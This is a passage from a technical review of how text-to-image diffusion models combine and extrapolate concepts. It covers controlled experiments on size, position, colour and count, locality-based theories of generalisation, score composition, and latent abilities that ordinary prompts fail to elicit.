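The scores for in-between positions and angles are weak evidence that the models can interpolate, because the training values were so close together that drawing the nearest one would always pass. Only size is a real test, since drawing the nearest training size would score about 70%. Extra runs with training angles 30° apart give better evidence. Drawing the nearest training angle would be 15° off at the midpoints, but the three models were off by only about 3°, 3° and 11° on average. So the models can fill gaps between known values, though not always precisely.

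The models extrapolated only slightly beyond the training range. In every run, they drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels, four beyond the training range, but from 27 pixels the circles came out squarish. Position accuracy was 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training square and 11% at 5.8 pixels, and circles meant to be farther out were drawn too close to the centre.

The averages depend on how far outside the training range the researchers tested. At distances of up to a sixth of the width of each training range, size scored 100%, rotation 68% and position 30%. The score of 51.5% for size therefore means that the model succeeds a little way out and then fails completely, rather than succeeding half of the time at every distance.

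For rotation, success on unseen angles depended heavily on chance. All ten runs used the same data and were practically identical on the training angles, so a test on those angles would not have shown which runs would fail elsewhere. On unseen angles, four runs were off by less than 2° on average, three by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 40°. The three worst drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows near 0°. These results fit the argument by Kong and colleagues that training does not determine the result for a missing case.

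Results for count were similarly erratic. One of the three runs failed on every new number except zero, for which it left the canvas empty. Another run usually drew one, eight and nine circles correctly but drew one to three when asked for none.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images of the same values, with about the same number of training steps, changed the results for values outside the training range by no more than the variation between runs. Moving the range helped. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. If this carries over to wine glasses, a thousand more photographs of half-full glasses would not help a model draw one filled to the brim.

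### More pairings or more pictures of each

Sethi and colleagues next tested unseen pairings of familiar shapes and colours. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 pairings, and they trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of them. Each training set had 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, so at a given size, more pairings meant fewer images of each. Models trained on more pairings still did better on the missing ones. Adding more images of the same pairings gave no consistent gain.

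They then varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy rose with the average number of colours in which each shape had appeared in training.

| Colours seen per shape | Number of set-ups | Accuracy on missing pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38% and 42% |
| 4 | 4 | 59%, 90%, 100% and 100% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 100% in all six |

Training on a shape that always appears in the same two colours does little to make the model represent shape and colour separately, while six colours seem to be enough. The percentage of possible pairings covered in training predicts accuracy less well. At 25% coverage, accuracy was 38% with four shapes and eight colours, but 100% with eight shapes and sixteen colours (an average of four colours per shape), though the second result comes from a single run. The number of colours per shape and the total number of pairings fitted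 the results about equally well, and twelve set-ups are too few to show which is the better predictor.

The choice of missing pairings made little difference in this experiment. Five random selections of 16 pairings gave 100% four times and 87.5% once. This is consistent with Okawa and colleagues' small-triangle result, because a random selection rarely leaves a shape with only one size or colour. The gaps in web photographs aren't random, though. Wine glasses appear with many liquids but are seldom full to the brim, so the link between the glass and its fill level is more like the small triangles than these random gaps.

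Other pairs of skills mostly followed the same pattern. The table shows the accuracy of the weaker skill in each pair on missing pairings, averaged over six runs.

| Pair of skills | Weaker skill | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
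| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

In these runs the number of images per pairing stayed the same, so higher coverage also meant more images and longer training. The experiment with a fixed total number of images is better evidence that coverage itself matters.

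Accuracy on combinations of shape and count never improved as coverage rose. In 79% of the pictures at the highest coverage, neighbouring objects merged into one blob that matched no shape. The objects stood in a row with narrow gaps, so drawing them slightly too wide could join them. But circles of different colours stood just as close together, and their count accuracy reached 97%, so the spacing can't be the whole explanation. The grid was also small, with only four shapes and three counts. Every value had to occur at least once in training, so the nominal 25% and 50% coverage settings were really 50% and 58%, and the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from the higher one.

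Results for combinations of size and shape improved but stayed below those for the other combinations. A radius of 12 pixels means something different for a triangle than for a circle, so the model can't simply apply a size learned on one shape to another. At the highest coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of radius 12 drawn about 8% too large.

### A harder test with two or more objects

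Sethi and colleagues' colour and shape test used one object per picture. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* used a program called MOSAIC to draw scenes with several objects, and paired ten colours with ten values of a second variable. The colour task required a sphere of one colour and a cube of another, the counting task required one to ten spheres of the same colour, and the spatial task required a coloured sphere in one of ten directions from a brown one.

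The training sets left out 10%, 30%, 50% or 80% of the pairings in a regular pattern, so that each value kept nine, seven, five or two partners. Accuracy on the missing pairings fell in all three tasks as more were left out. It held up best for colour, then counting, then spatial relations. When half of the pairings were missing, errors in colour and number were close to the target. Purple shifted towards red or blue, and counts were usually off by one. Errors in direction were widely scattered, which suggests that the model had not properly learned direction separately from colour.

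More data helped here, unlike in the Princeton experiments. Accuracy on missing pairings rose as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images, but a gap remained, and accuracy levelled off with longer training. The Princeton range of 5,000 to 15,000 images may have been too narrow to show an effect, or scenes with several objects may need more examples. Image classifiers show the same decline when researchers hold out pairings, and in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), switching to a transformer network didn't reduce it.

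### When one value is out of range

If a model has learned position and shape separately, asking it for a familiar shape in an unfamiliar position should cause errors only in position. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together. The table gives the share of pictures in which each attribute was correct.

| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
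|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 80% | 0% | 32% | 100% |

An unfamiliar size affected nothing else, but an unfamiliar position also made the shape wrong in most pictures and the size wrong in some. In 65% of those pictures, the object was malformed and matched no shape. That would explain why the colour stayed correct, since a misshapen red object is still red. The same thing happened when models learned only two skills: with position out of range, correct sizes fell from nearly 100% to 9%, and correct angles from 100% to 54%.

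These models had learned position on a coarse grid, and the test column lay seven pixels beyond its edge. Only one four-skill model and two three-skill models exist. The size of the damage differed considerably between the three-skill models, which got 20% and 60% of shapes correct, but the effect was in the same direction each time.

### Numbers, words and network design

The way the model received a value had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Sethi and colleagues' standard version passes the number through a linear layer, so a radius of 21 is represented just beyond a radius of 20. Replacing this with the wave-like codes that transformers normally use for word positions cut accuracy on out-of-range sizes from 51.5% to 7% or 10%, depending on the code, and for rotation from 68% to 27% or 38%.

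Rotation also had an advantage because the model received the angle as its sine and cosine, the pair Güzelant and colleagues used for clock hands, which put 359° and 1° close together. The missing angles around 0° therefore had training angles on both sides. When the position and rotation model received the angle in a form without this property, and had trained on only four angles, it drew nearly every new arrow at the closest of those four.

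The models did much worse on unseen values when they received sizes and angles as text. In one run for each skill, the researchers replaced the number with a sentence stating it and passed the sentence through CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy on training values stayed the same, but on values between them it fell from 97% to 13% for size and from 100% to 61% for rotation. Outside the training range it was 0% for size and 8% for rotation. A model that receives sizes as text can apparently learn each sentence as a separate label without learning that 12.5 lies between 12 and 13. In the MOSAIC experiments, CLIP caused no such drop and even helped somewhat with missing pairings. Most of the values there were ones that ordinary words name well, such as colours and numbers up to ten.

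Imprecise or incomplete training labels can also make a model less reliable on unseen combinations. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, reused Okawa and colleagues' shapes and labelled them with exact values, such as the precise hue. Replacing these values with two categories per concept made the results on unseen combinations less stable. Randomly omitting each label 10% of the time usually made the model fail on some of these combinations, even though the test requests were complete. Web captions leave out far more than a tenth of what a picture shows. If the effect is general, better captions might help models combine concepts even when the pictures stay the same.

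Farid and colleagues also compared diffusion models, most of which predict continuous values, with MaskGIT, which picks each piece of the image from a fixed codebook. MaskGIT was much worse at generating combinations missing from the training data. Two intermediate designs, which fill in masked pieces as MaskGIT does but predict continuous values, matched or nearly matched diffusion. The same difference appeared in driving videos when the researchers left two pairings of turning direction and time of day out of the training data, though both types of model did poorly in absolute terms. Adding a training objective with continuous targets to MaskGIT closed part of the gap.

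X-Omni, the research model that generates images from tokens, also uses a codebook, so it might share this handicap. But GPT-4o's success with unusual requests shows that producing an image piece by piece doesn't prevent a model from combining concepts. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-4o's pieces come from a codebook.

No design was best at everything in the Princeton experiments. A U-Net, the older type of diffusion network, scored 80% on new counts, where the transformer scored 52.5%, but only 11% on new angles. A transformer with 306 million parameters did better than the small one on count (72%) and position (43%), and slightly worse on size and rotation. Working on a compressed image, as Stable Diffusion does, lowered accuracy on new sizes from 51.5% to 7%, although part of the loss came from cutting the image into only 16 pieces. With 64 pieces, accuracy was 36%. Whether Bradley's models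 could draw more objects than they had trained on also depended on how positions were represented.

### From 64 pixels to commercial models

Okawa and colleagues compare their method to studying mice before people, and warn that such results should not be applied directly to large models. A network with 22 million parameters that draws one circle on a plain background is very different from FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters.

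Some of the findings hold in more realistic settings. The MOSAIC researchers replaced spheres with ten kinds of object, such as bicycles, couches, dogs and laptops, which could partly hide one another. The model still did worse on pairs it had never seen together as more pairs were missing from the training data, and it often drew only one of the two objects. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on 1,500 captioned pictures, it got better at spatial relations and worse at counting, although its training error fell for both. Counting had behaved similarly in the small models, where accuracy with 10,000 pictures peaked early and then declined.

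Sethi and colleagues also gave simple prompts to eight existing text-to-image models. They asked for one to ten red circles, a circle in one of nine parts of the picture, a circle of one of six sizes, or an arrow pointing in one of eight directions. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Count | Position | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 33% | 11% | 27% | 14% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 41% | 32% | 20% | 36% |
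| Shuttle 3 | 49% | 61% | 17% | 32% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 58% | 89% | 17% | 74% |

None of the eight models did better than chance on size, even though a diameter within 25% of the request counted as correct. For each extra pixel of diameter requested, the measured diameter grew by at most 0.08 pixels, when it should have grown by one. The newest model in the table was far ahead on position and direction, which suggests that these skills improve with better models.

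The failure on size, like the failure on clocks, seems to come from the text rather than the images. Web images surely include circles of every size from a tenth to nine tenths of the frame, so this is unlikely to be a failure of extrapolation. But hardly anyone writes a circle's diameter in a caption, and text is a poor way to convey a number.

Limited coverage may be a smaller problem for large models than the small models' percentages suggest. If a model must see a shape in about six colours before it treats shape and colour as separate, common objects on the web easily appear in that many, even though the training set covers only a minute fraction of all possible scenes. This would fit the good results for prompts such as a cat eating sushi with chopsticks. The exceptions would then be concepts that nearly always appear with the same other concept, and quantities outside the range that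 people photograph. The experiments don't establish that six, or any other number, is the threshold for objects in real photographs.

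## What inside a model lets it recombine what it has learned?

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would never draw anything new. Its training set is a finite list of images, and the ideal score is a weighted average of pulls towards them:

$$\nabla \log p(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_k W_k(z)\,(\alpha x_k - z)$$

Here z is the noisy image, α and σ are the amounts of image and noise, x_k is the k-th training image, and W_k is the probability that z is a noisy copy of x_k. As z gets closer to one training image, that image's weight W_k rises and the pull towards it grows, so denoising ends with an exact copy. The network can therefore produce something original only if it fails to learn this score.

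*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how a convolutional network, an older type of image network, can recombine its training images because it falls short of the ideal score. The network calculates each pixel's update from a limited patch around that pixel and applies the same calculation everywhere in the picture. The best score possible under these limits has the same form as the ideal one, but its weights come from comparing patches instead of whole images, and a patch can match a training patch from any position. Different parts of the canvas can therefore move towards different training images, producing a mosaic of patches that agree with their neighbours.

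If the training set contains only an all-black image and an all-white one, a model that uses the ideal score can produce only those two. A model that uses only the 3 × 3 patch around each pixel can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. It can produce stripes two pixels wide, for example, but not a single black pixel on a white background.

The formulas predict what a trained network will draw from given starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure only one thing on the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as denoising proceeds. They compared the predictions with the output of small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, faces and small photographs. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each collection. This is strong evidence because the theory predicted individual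 pictures, not just averages.

The networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formulas also produced the same faulty pictures from the same noise. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there are elsewhere.

Most current image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For a small network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that copies whole training images. The network often drew a recognisable object where the formulas gave a jumble of patches in a similar arrangement.

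Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov and colleagues attribute it to the statistics of the training images rather than the design of the network. According to *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), neither explanation is enough, since changing the number of channels in a network, or how it treats the borders of an image, visibly changes what it draws. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that work with discrete tokens. For models that fill in masked tokens, though, locality and the denoising process weren't enough to determine how the model generalises.

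### One condition for each region

Kamb and Ganguli's theory doesn't cover prompts or lists of positions. Bradley adds them with the idea of a local conditional score, in which the update at each pixel depends on only some of the pixels and only some of the conditions. For pixel i,

$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{z_i} \log p(z_{N_i} \mid c_{L_i})$$

where N_i is the set of pixels that matter for pixel i and L_i is the set of conditions that matter. Both sets can change with the noise level. If a user asks for objects at four positions, L_i for a pixel in the lower left corner might contain only the position nearest that corner.

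A second definition, conditional projective composition, describes the pictures instead of the calculation. Each condition c_j governs its own region M_j, the regions don't overlap, and their contents vary independently:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_K) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid \varnothing) \times \prod_j p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

The first factor covers the pixels that no requested condition governs, and ∅ means "no condition".

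Bradley proves that the two definitions are equivalent when the sets N_i and L_i match the regions. The case of two conditions shows why. Let c₁ govern the left half of the picture, A, and c₂ the right half, B. Then

$$\log p(z \mid c_1, c_2) = \log p(z_A \mid c_1) + \log p(z_B \mid c_2)$$

This is true at every noise level, because the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. The score at a pixel in the left half is the derivative of the log-density with respect to that pixel. The second term doesn't contain the pixel, so its derivative is zero, and the update depends only on the left half and c₁.

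The converse also holds. If every update in the left half depends only on A and c₁, changing a pixel on the right never changes an update on the left. The mixed second derivative of log p is then zero for any pair of pixels from different halves, so log p is a sum of one function of A and one function of B. Exponentiating the sum gives back the product.

Suppose a training set has pictures of a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and of a horse on the left and an owl on the right, but none of a dog with an owl. With a local conditional score, the left half of a dog-and-owl picture gets the same updates as the left half of a dog-and-cat picture, and the right half gets the same updates as the right half of a horse-and-owl picture. A model that generates the training pairs correctly will therefore generate the new pair correctly too. Ten animals on each side make 100 pairs, but the model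 has only 20 half-pictures to learn.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such a score, because other scores can fit the training pairs equally well. Fewer of these alternatives fit when the training set has more pairings, which may be why coverage helps.

Regions of real pictures are rarely fully independent. Bradley also shows that if the regions are only approximately independent, the local score is approximately right, and that the approximation improves as noise increases. A model could therefore determine the number and position of objects locally in the early, noisier steps and the less separable details later.

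### From three objects to nine

The CLEVR models described earlier, which drew simple solids at requested positions, provide the main test. Bradley gave them all the same type of network, with 124 million parameters, and 500,000 training images for each number of objects. They received the positions in one of three ways:

- A 16 × 16 grid marked every object in the picture.
- The same kind of grid marked one object, chosen at random.
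- A list gave the coordinates of every object, in random order.

The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw. For the last two rows, Bradley forced the network to calculate locally.

| How the model received positions | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
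| List | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, forced locality | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, forced locality | not tested | 9 | not tested |

To test whether the successful model was local, Bradley removed one position at a time and measured how much the update at each pixel changed. In the model with every object marked, pixels near a requested position responded mainly to that position during the noisiest steps. In the other two models, they responded to several distant positions or to none. Near the end of denoising, the updates in all three models depended largely on neighbouring pixels rather than the positions, as in Kamb and Ganguli's theory. Across a wider set of models, those with more local responses also generalised further beyond the number of objects they had trained on.

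That correlation doesn't show that locality causes the success, so Bradley rebuilt the failing model with one object marked. The new version denoises each 8 × 8 cell of the picture from a 40 × 40 patch around it. It receives only the marks inside that patch and the patch's position. With the same training images and marks, the limit rose from 2 to 9. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole picture, the model failed again, so the improvement came from the restriction and not from another feature of the new design.

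Among models trained on single objects, the standard network always drew exactly one object, even when the request contained no positions. The local version drew up to five, though some of them merged.

These limits are generous, because a model passes if it draws the requested number of objects or more at least half the time and is rarely more than two short. The rebuilt model has a limit of 9, but when the request had nine positions, it drew exactly nine objects in only 34% of the pictures, ten in 31% and eight in 28%. The extra objects may come from the training pictures, where most objects had no mark. The local list model drew nine or more only 43% of the time, which seems to fall just short of Bradley's threshold, and it often misplaced objects even when there were three or fewer.

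### Style and content in the same pixels

Separate regions can't explain every success, because some concepts have no fixed place in the picture. A style such as "watercolour" changes every pixel of a cat eating sushi, and a colour can appear anywhere. Bradley also trained a model that received a list of colours instead of positions. After training on one to five objects, it managed up to seven colours, though Bradley judged only 64 pictures per setting and counted a setting as a success if a quarter of them were correct.

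Bradley extends the theory to such cases by replacing pixels with features, which are numbers that an invertible function computes from the picture. If some features describe style and others content, and the style words affect only the first group and the content words only the second, the same proof applies to the features. The network must then also learn this function and its inverse, in a different version for each noise level, because adding noise to the pixels isn't the same as adding noise to the features. Bradley says it is unclear how feasible this is.

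Bradley looked for these structures in a real text-to-image model, SDXL. One prompt asked for a dog on the left, a horse in the centre and a cat on the right. Each pixel's update depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise, but each word had almost the same influence everywhere. "Dog" affected the right side of the picture about as much as the left. As the theory would predict, SDXL rarely put all three animals in the correct places.

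The evidence for separate features is weaker. If two concepts govern separate features, they should push the features in perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0. Bradley measured the directions inside SDXL for 24 short prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. The similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 for prompts in the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 for prompts in different categories. The ratio between the two was 1.4 to 1.6, hardly higher than the 1.42 Bradley measured in the finished pictures. The similarity between categories was also well above 0, and even 0 wouldn't prove that the features are separate. Bradley calls the SDXL experiments only suggestive.

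SDXL's training data are also undisclosed, so Bradley repeated the measurement on a model trained on 50 million known images from Flickr and got similar ratios. A search of the captions showed that even an odd combination can already be in the training data, which included a cat eating sushi, painted on the wall of a restaurant-like room. The data had nothing resembling a cow jumping over a candlestick, yet the model drew some plausible pictures of one.

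### Adding scores while the model draws

Developers can also impose the separation during generation by calculating a score for each concept and adding them up. Suppose one model has trained on photographs of someone's dog, another on oil paintings and a third on pictures in general. To paint the dog in oils, the program follows

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{dog}} + \nabla \log p_{\text{oil}} - \nabla \log p_{\text{general}}$$

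This often works, even though neither the dog model nor the painting model was trained on an oil painting of that dog. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out when it should work. For objects at separate positions, the difference between the score for "an object here" and the score for an empty scene is zero except near that position. Adding these differences is therefore like pasting each object onto an empty background.

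When Bradley and colleagues subtracted a background score for scenes with one object at a random position, instead of the score for an empty scene, requests for many objects often produced none. A scene with only one object is empty everywhere else, so each requested object cancels the others.

The method can also fail for less obvious reasons. Yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. A yellow object differs from the grey background mainly in the image's blue channel, and the method worked only when the other object's blue value was close to the background's.

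Calculating guidance separately for each concept can help even when a single model has trained on both. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (*OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, 2026) trained models on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, then tested them on eight pairs missing from the training set, with 300 pictures of each. The diffusion model made 323 errors when it received both digits together, and 171 when the guidance for each digit was calculated separately and the two were added.

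Using the separate calculation for only the first 15% of the denoising steps raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from 87.2%, which was most of the possible gain. This fits Bradley's result that pictures are easiest to separate at high noise. In flow matching, a related method that moves noise towards an image along a learned path, the best time to use the calculation came slightly later, and the gain was only 1.1 points, from a higher starting accuracy of 94.2%.

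### Concepts that share space

This method suits two digits side by side because each has its own half of the picture. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) tests it on pictures of rooms. A couch and a framed painting occupy separate areas, the floor and the wall, but a couch and a coffee table have to share the floor.

When the training pictures included many rooms with both objects in a pair, adding scores usually produced a couch and a painting together, though it sometimes left one out. It often failed to draw both a couch and a coffee table, and the objects came out warped. When such rooms were rare in training, the couch and painting appeared together only occasionally, and the couch and coffee table never did. These results come from example pictures, not counted success rates.

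Soiffer and colleagues distinguish two causes. First, adding scores is only approximate once the images contain noise, unless the concepts govern separate parts of the picture. A known correction runs several candidate pictures in parallel and favours those that fit the target better. It helped with the couch and the table when the training set had many pictures of both.

The second cause is that the network's scores are inaccurate for pictures unlike its training images, and here the correction made the results worse. In a two-dimensional test where the concepts were fully separate, a network trained on 10,000 samples per condition produced a distribution 0.39 from the correct one without the correction and 2.82 from it when the correction used 256 candidates. With exact scores, the distance was about 0.11 either way. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in cases like this no technique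 applied only during generation can efficiently solve the problem for an ordinary diffusion model. Bradley's rebuilt network probably avoids part of the problem, because it processes a patch of couch the same way whether or not a painting hangs above it.

Kong and colleagues argue that theories based on separate regions can't describe interactions in which objects touch, such as a peacock eating rice, where the beak has to touch the rice. In their account, the words determine high-level concepts such as "peacock" and "rice", these determine parts such as a beak, a tail or a pecking motion, and the parts determine the pixels.

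A new combination is possible if the values that determine each part have occurred together in some training combination. Different parts can draw on different training combinations, so the pecking can come from pictures of chickens eating rice and the tail from pictures of peacocks. The condition is easier to meet when each part depends on few others. Kong and colleagues therefore trained a model with a penalty that made each concept influence less of the picture, and they report better benchmark results. However, their theorem assumes that a model has learned the right parts, and training on web images doesn't guarantee this.

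Shadows and occlusion cause milder problems. The solids in Bradley's scenes could hide one another or cast shadows on their neighbours, so their regions were not fully independent. The models could still go beyond their training range, but adding objects made the scenes more crowded and so less separable.

None of these studies tested wine glasses or clocks, so applying their findings to those cases is inference. A wine glass and its fill level affect the same pixels, so a model cannot separate them by region. In Kong and colleagues' terms, a model trained without full wine glasses could still draw one if it had learned rims and liquids as parts that different vessels share.

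Clock hands mostly cover different pixels, but a time such as 2:35 determines the position of both. The method that let Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw requested times conditioned each hand on its own angle vector. For much of the training, it confined each vector to its own hand. This resembles Bradley's restriction and may be part of why the method worked.

Cleanly separated conditions aren't always enough, though. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, an encoder designed to keep the concepts apart barely improved the results on missing combinations. The researchers conclude that the diffusion network itself has a limited ability to bind and recombine concepts.

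### Finding the parts in a reference picture

Adding scores requires someone to name the concepts first. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, instead start from a single picture that shows the unseen combination:

1. The program adds different amounts of noise to the picture.
2. From each noisy copy, it follows the model's score uphill to a local peak of probability. The peaks are clean pictures. Those found at high noise tend to show broad types, and those found at low noise resemble particular images.
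3. It keeps a few peaks, adding each time the one that best explains the pixels that the others explain badly.
4. It combines them into one probability distribution, in which each peak counts most at the pixels it matches best. The score of this distribution then replaces the prompt's prediction in the guidance formula.

One test used handwritten digits in four colours on four background colours, which make 160 combinations. The model trained on 120 of them. For the other 40, Wang and colleagues compared the model's images with other pictures of the same combination, using a score that rewards both realism and variety. The method scored 63%, and 76% after brief further training on pictures it had produced. Combining the most similar training classes instead scored about 5%.

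The advantage was much smaller in a test on photographs of faces, which covered 23 missing combinations of attributes such as blond hair and a smile. The method scored 16%, or 25% with the further training, while generating close variations of the reference picture scored 20%.

This method needs no list of concepts, but it needs a picture of the result, so it doesn't help a user who has only a text description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests recombine factors the model has already learned. In a few cases the method produced what looked like a new factor by interpolating between learned ones, but the researchers leave learning new concepts to future work.

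## Does a failed prompt show that the ability is missing?

If a model draws a half-full wine glass when prompted for a full one, there are three possible explanations. It may be unable to draw a full one. It may be able to, but have such a strong default that ordinary wording rarely overcomes it. Or it may be able to, but the words in the prompt don't activate the ability.

If a model draws what was requested after more attempts or a more explicit prompt, it had the ability but defaulted to something else. Nano Banana 2 left a gap at the top of the glass until the prompt ruled one out, and the models in the DIMCIM benchmark drew passenger aeroplanes until a prompt specified military ones. If no wording works but another kind of input does, the problem is with describing the image in words. MAI Image 2.5 drew none of the requested clock times from text but all of them from diagrams. However,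 the more of the finished picture an input contains, the less a success shows about the model's ability.

The claim that a model can't draw something is the hardest to establish, because the only evidence for it is failed attempts and someone may later find a prompt that works.

### How many failures are enough?

A single failed prompt is weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the result also depends on the random noise the generator starts from. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on requests for four objects in 480 scenes, using the same five random seeds (the numbers that fix the noise) for each. The best seed gave the right count 41% of the time and the worst 28%. On requests for two to six objects, using only seeds that had done well in earlier tests raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0%, with no change to the model.

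More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate p that is plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n. This upper limit is about 9% after 32 failures, 2.3% after 128, and 0.3% after 1,024.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded pictures that an automatic checker accepted. The original failed all 128 attempts at 20 prompts that the trained version solved, but it solved ten of them when given 1,024 attempts. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The original may be able to solve even those, because people checked only the pictures that two automatic judges had accepted, and the judges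 may have rejected correct ones.

Sometimes a prompt fails because the scoring is at fault. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found that the same base model scored zero out of 32 on "a purple bear" because the detector labelled its purple toy bears "teddy bear". When they accepted that label, every picture passed.

### Abilities that ordinary requests miss

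In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied when a model acquires an ability. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, leaving out small blue ones. The models received colour and size as numbers. During training, the researchers repeatedly requested a small blue circle and had a classifier judge the colour and size of the result. They plotted the two accuracies against each other in what they call a concept space. A model that always draws the circle correctly appears in the top right corner.

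At first the model learned whichever attribute differed more visibly in the training pictures and got the other wrong, so when asked for a small blue circle, it drew a large blue one or a small red one. Its output then shifted abruptly towards small blue circles. Around that shift, at about 6,000 training steps, two unusual ways of asking for a small blue circle began to work.

1. The researchers exaggerated the request. If blue in the training set meant red, green and blue values of about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they asked for something as extreme as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
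2. They changed the vector h into which the network converts the request, adding some of the direction for "blue" and removing some of the direction for "large":

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Both methods worked in all five training runs. The ordinary request began to work only at about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never worked in the others.

These methods push hard towards "small" and "blue", but the push can't produce a small blue circle by itself, since it failed before the turn. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished network that converts requests into vectors and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the unusual ones. The rest of the network could evidently draw the circle before the conversion of ordinary requests worked.

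One image generator was trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women wearing hats. After 2 million training steps, an ordinary prompt for a woman in a hat still produced a woman without one. Changing the model's internal vectors, however, produced the hat from about 500,000 steps onward.

In another experiment, incomplete labels widened the gap between what the models could draw and what they drew on request. Park and colleagues trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and hid the word "red" from half of the red triangles' labels. After 2,000 steps, three of five models couldn't draw a blue triangle on request, but exaggerated requests worked in all five after about 1,000 steps. When "red" was missing from all the red triangles' labels, the models drew only red triangles. Captions that never mention how full a wine glass is might have a similar effect.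 But these models were tiny and had only two concepts, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are more complicated.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) partly supports this account with a parallel result in language models. Copying learned attention patterns, which determine which previous words a model uses, into an earlier version of the model brought out an ability before it arose naturally. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than success with an exaggerated request, because the earlier version had not yet learned the copied patterns.

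*ELROND* (2026) shifted the vector for a concept's word in a fast version of SDXL, and the model drew more varied examples of the concept. An AI judge confirmed that the variation was in the concept itself and not just the background. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to strengthen "hairy" in "a hairy frog" by separating it from the ordinary frog, though the method struggles with abstract words such as "aura". Both results are consistent with a model that can draw more than it does by default.

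Newer image generators have a second, stronger text encoder, yet they still attach colours to the wrong objects. *ORCA* (2026) attributes this to the connection between words and pictures, arguing that the encoder preserves the necessary information but in a form that suits language better than images. This can't be the whole explanation, because a cleaner encoder barely helped in the experiments in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*.

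### Training on pictures of empty things

Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) tried to teach image generators to draw empty things, such as a kitchen counter with no food on it, without photographs. In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, they describe how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed about 3,000 objects and wrote prompts showing them empty. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew several candidates for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini discarded those that didn't look empty. GPT-4o-mini also reworded the prompts, so that "an empty table" might become "a table without any bottles on it".

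This produced 7,600 captioned pictures, which the researchers used to fine-tune five models. The table gives the share of pictures that GPT-4o-mini judged correct, on the researchers' own 200 prompts and on 214 prompts from a public benchmark.

| Model | Own prompts, before | Own prompts, after | Public prompts, before | Public prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 54% | 16% | 21% |
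| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31% | 54% | 16% | 23% |
| SDXL | 33% | 56% | 15% | 23% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19% | 56% | 11% | 22% |
| OmniGen | 20% | 44% | 13% | 23% |

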